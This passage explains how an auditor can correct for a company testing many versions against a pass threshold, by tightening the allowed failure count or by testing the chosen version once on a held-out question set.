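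The auditor can correct for repeated attempts if the company records how many versions it tested. For 20 versions, the auditor can allow only five failures in 500 pairs instead of nine, which reduces the chance that any of the 20 passes by luck from 75% to about 5%. Alternatively, the developers can choose their best version using one set of questions and test it once on another set that they have never seen.
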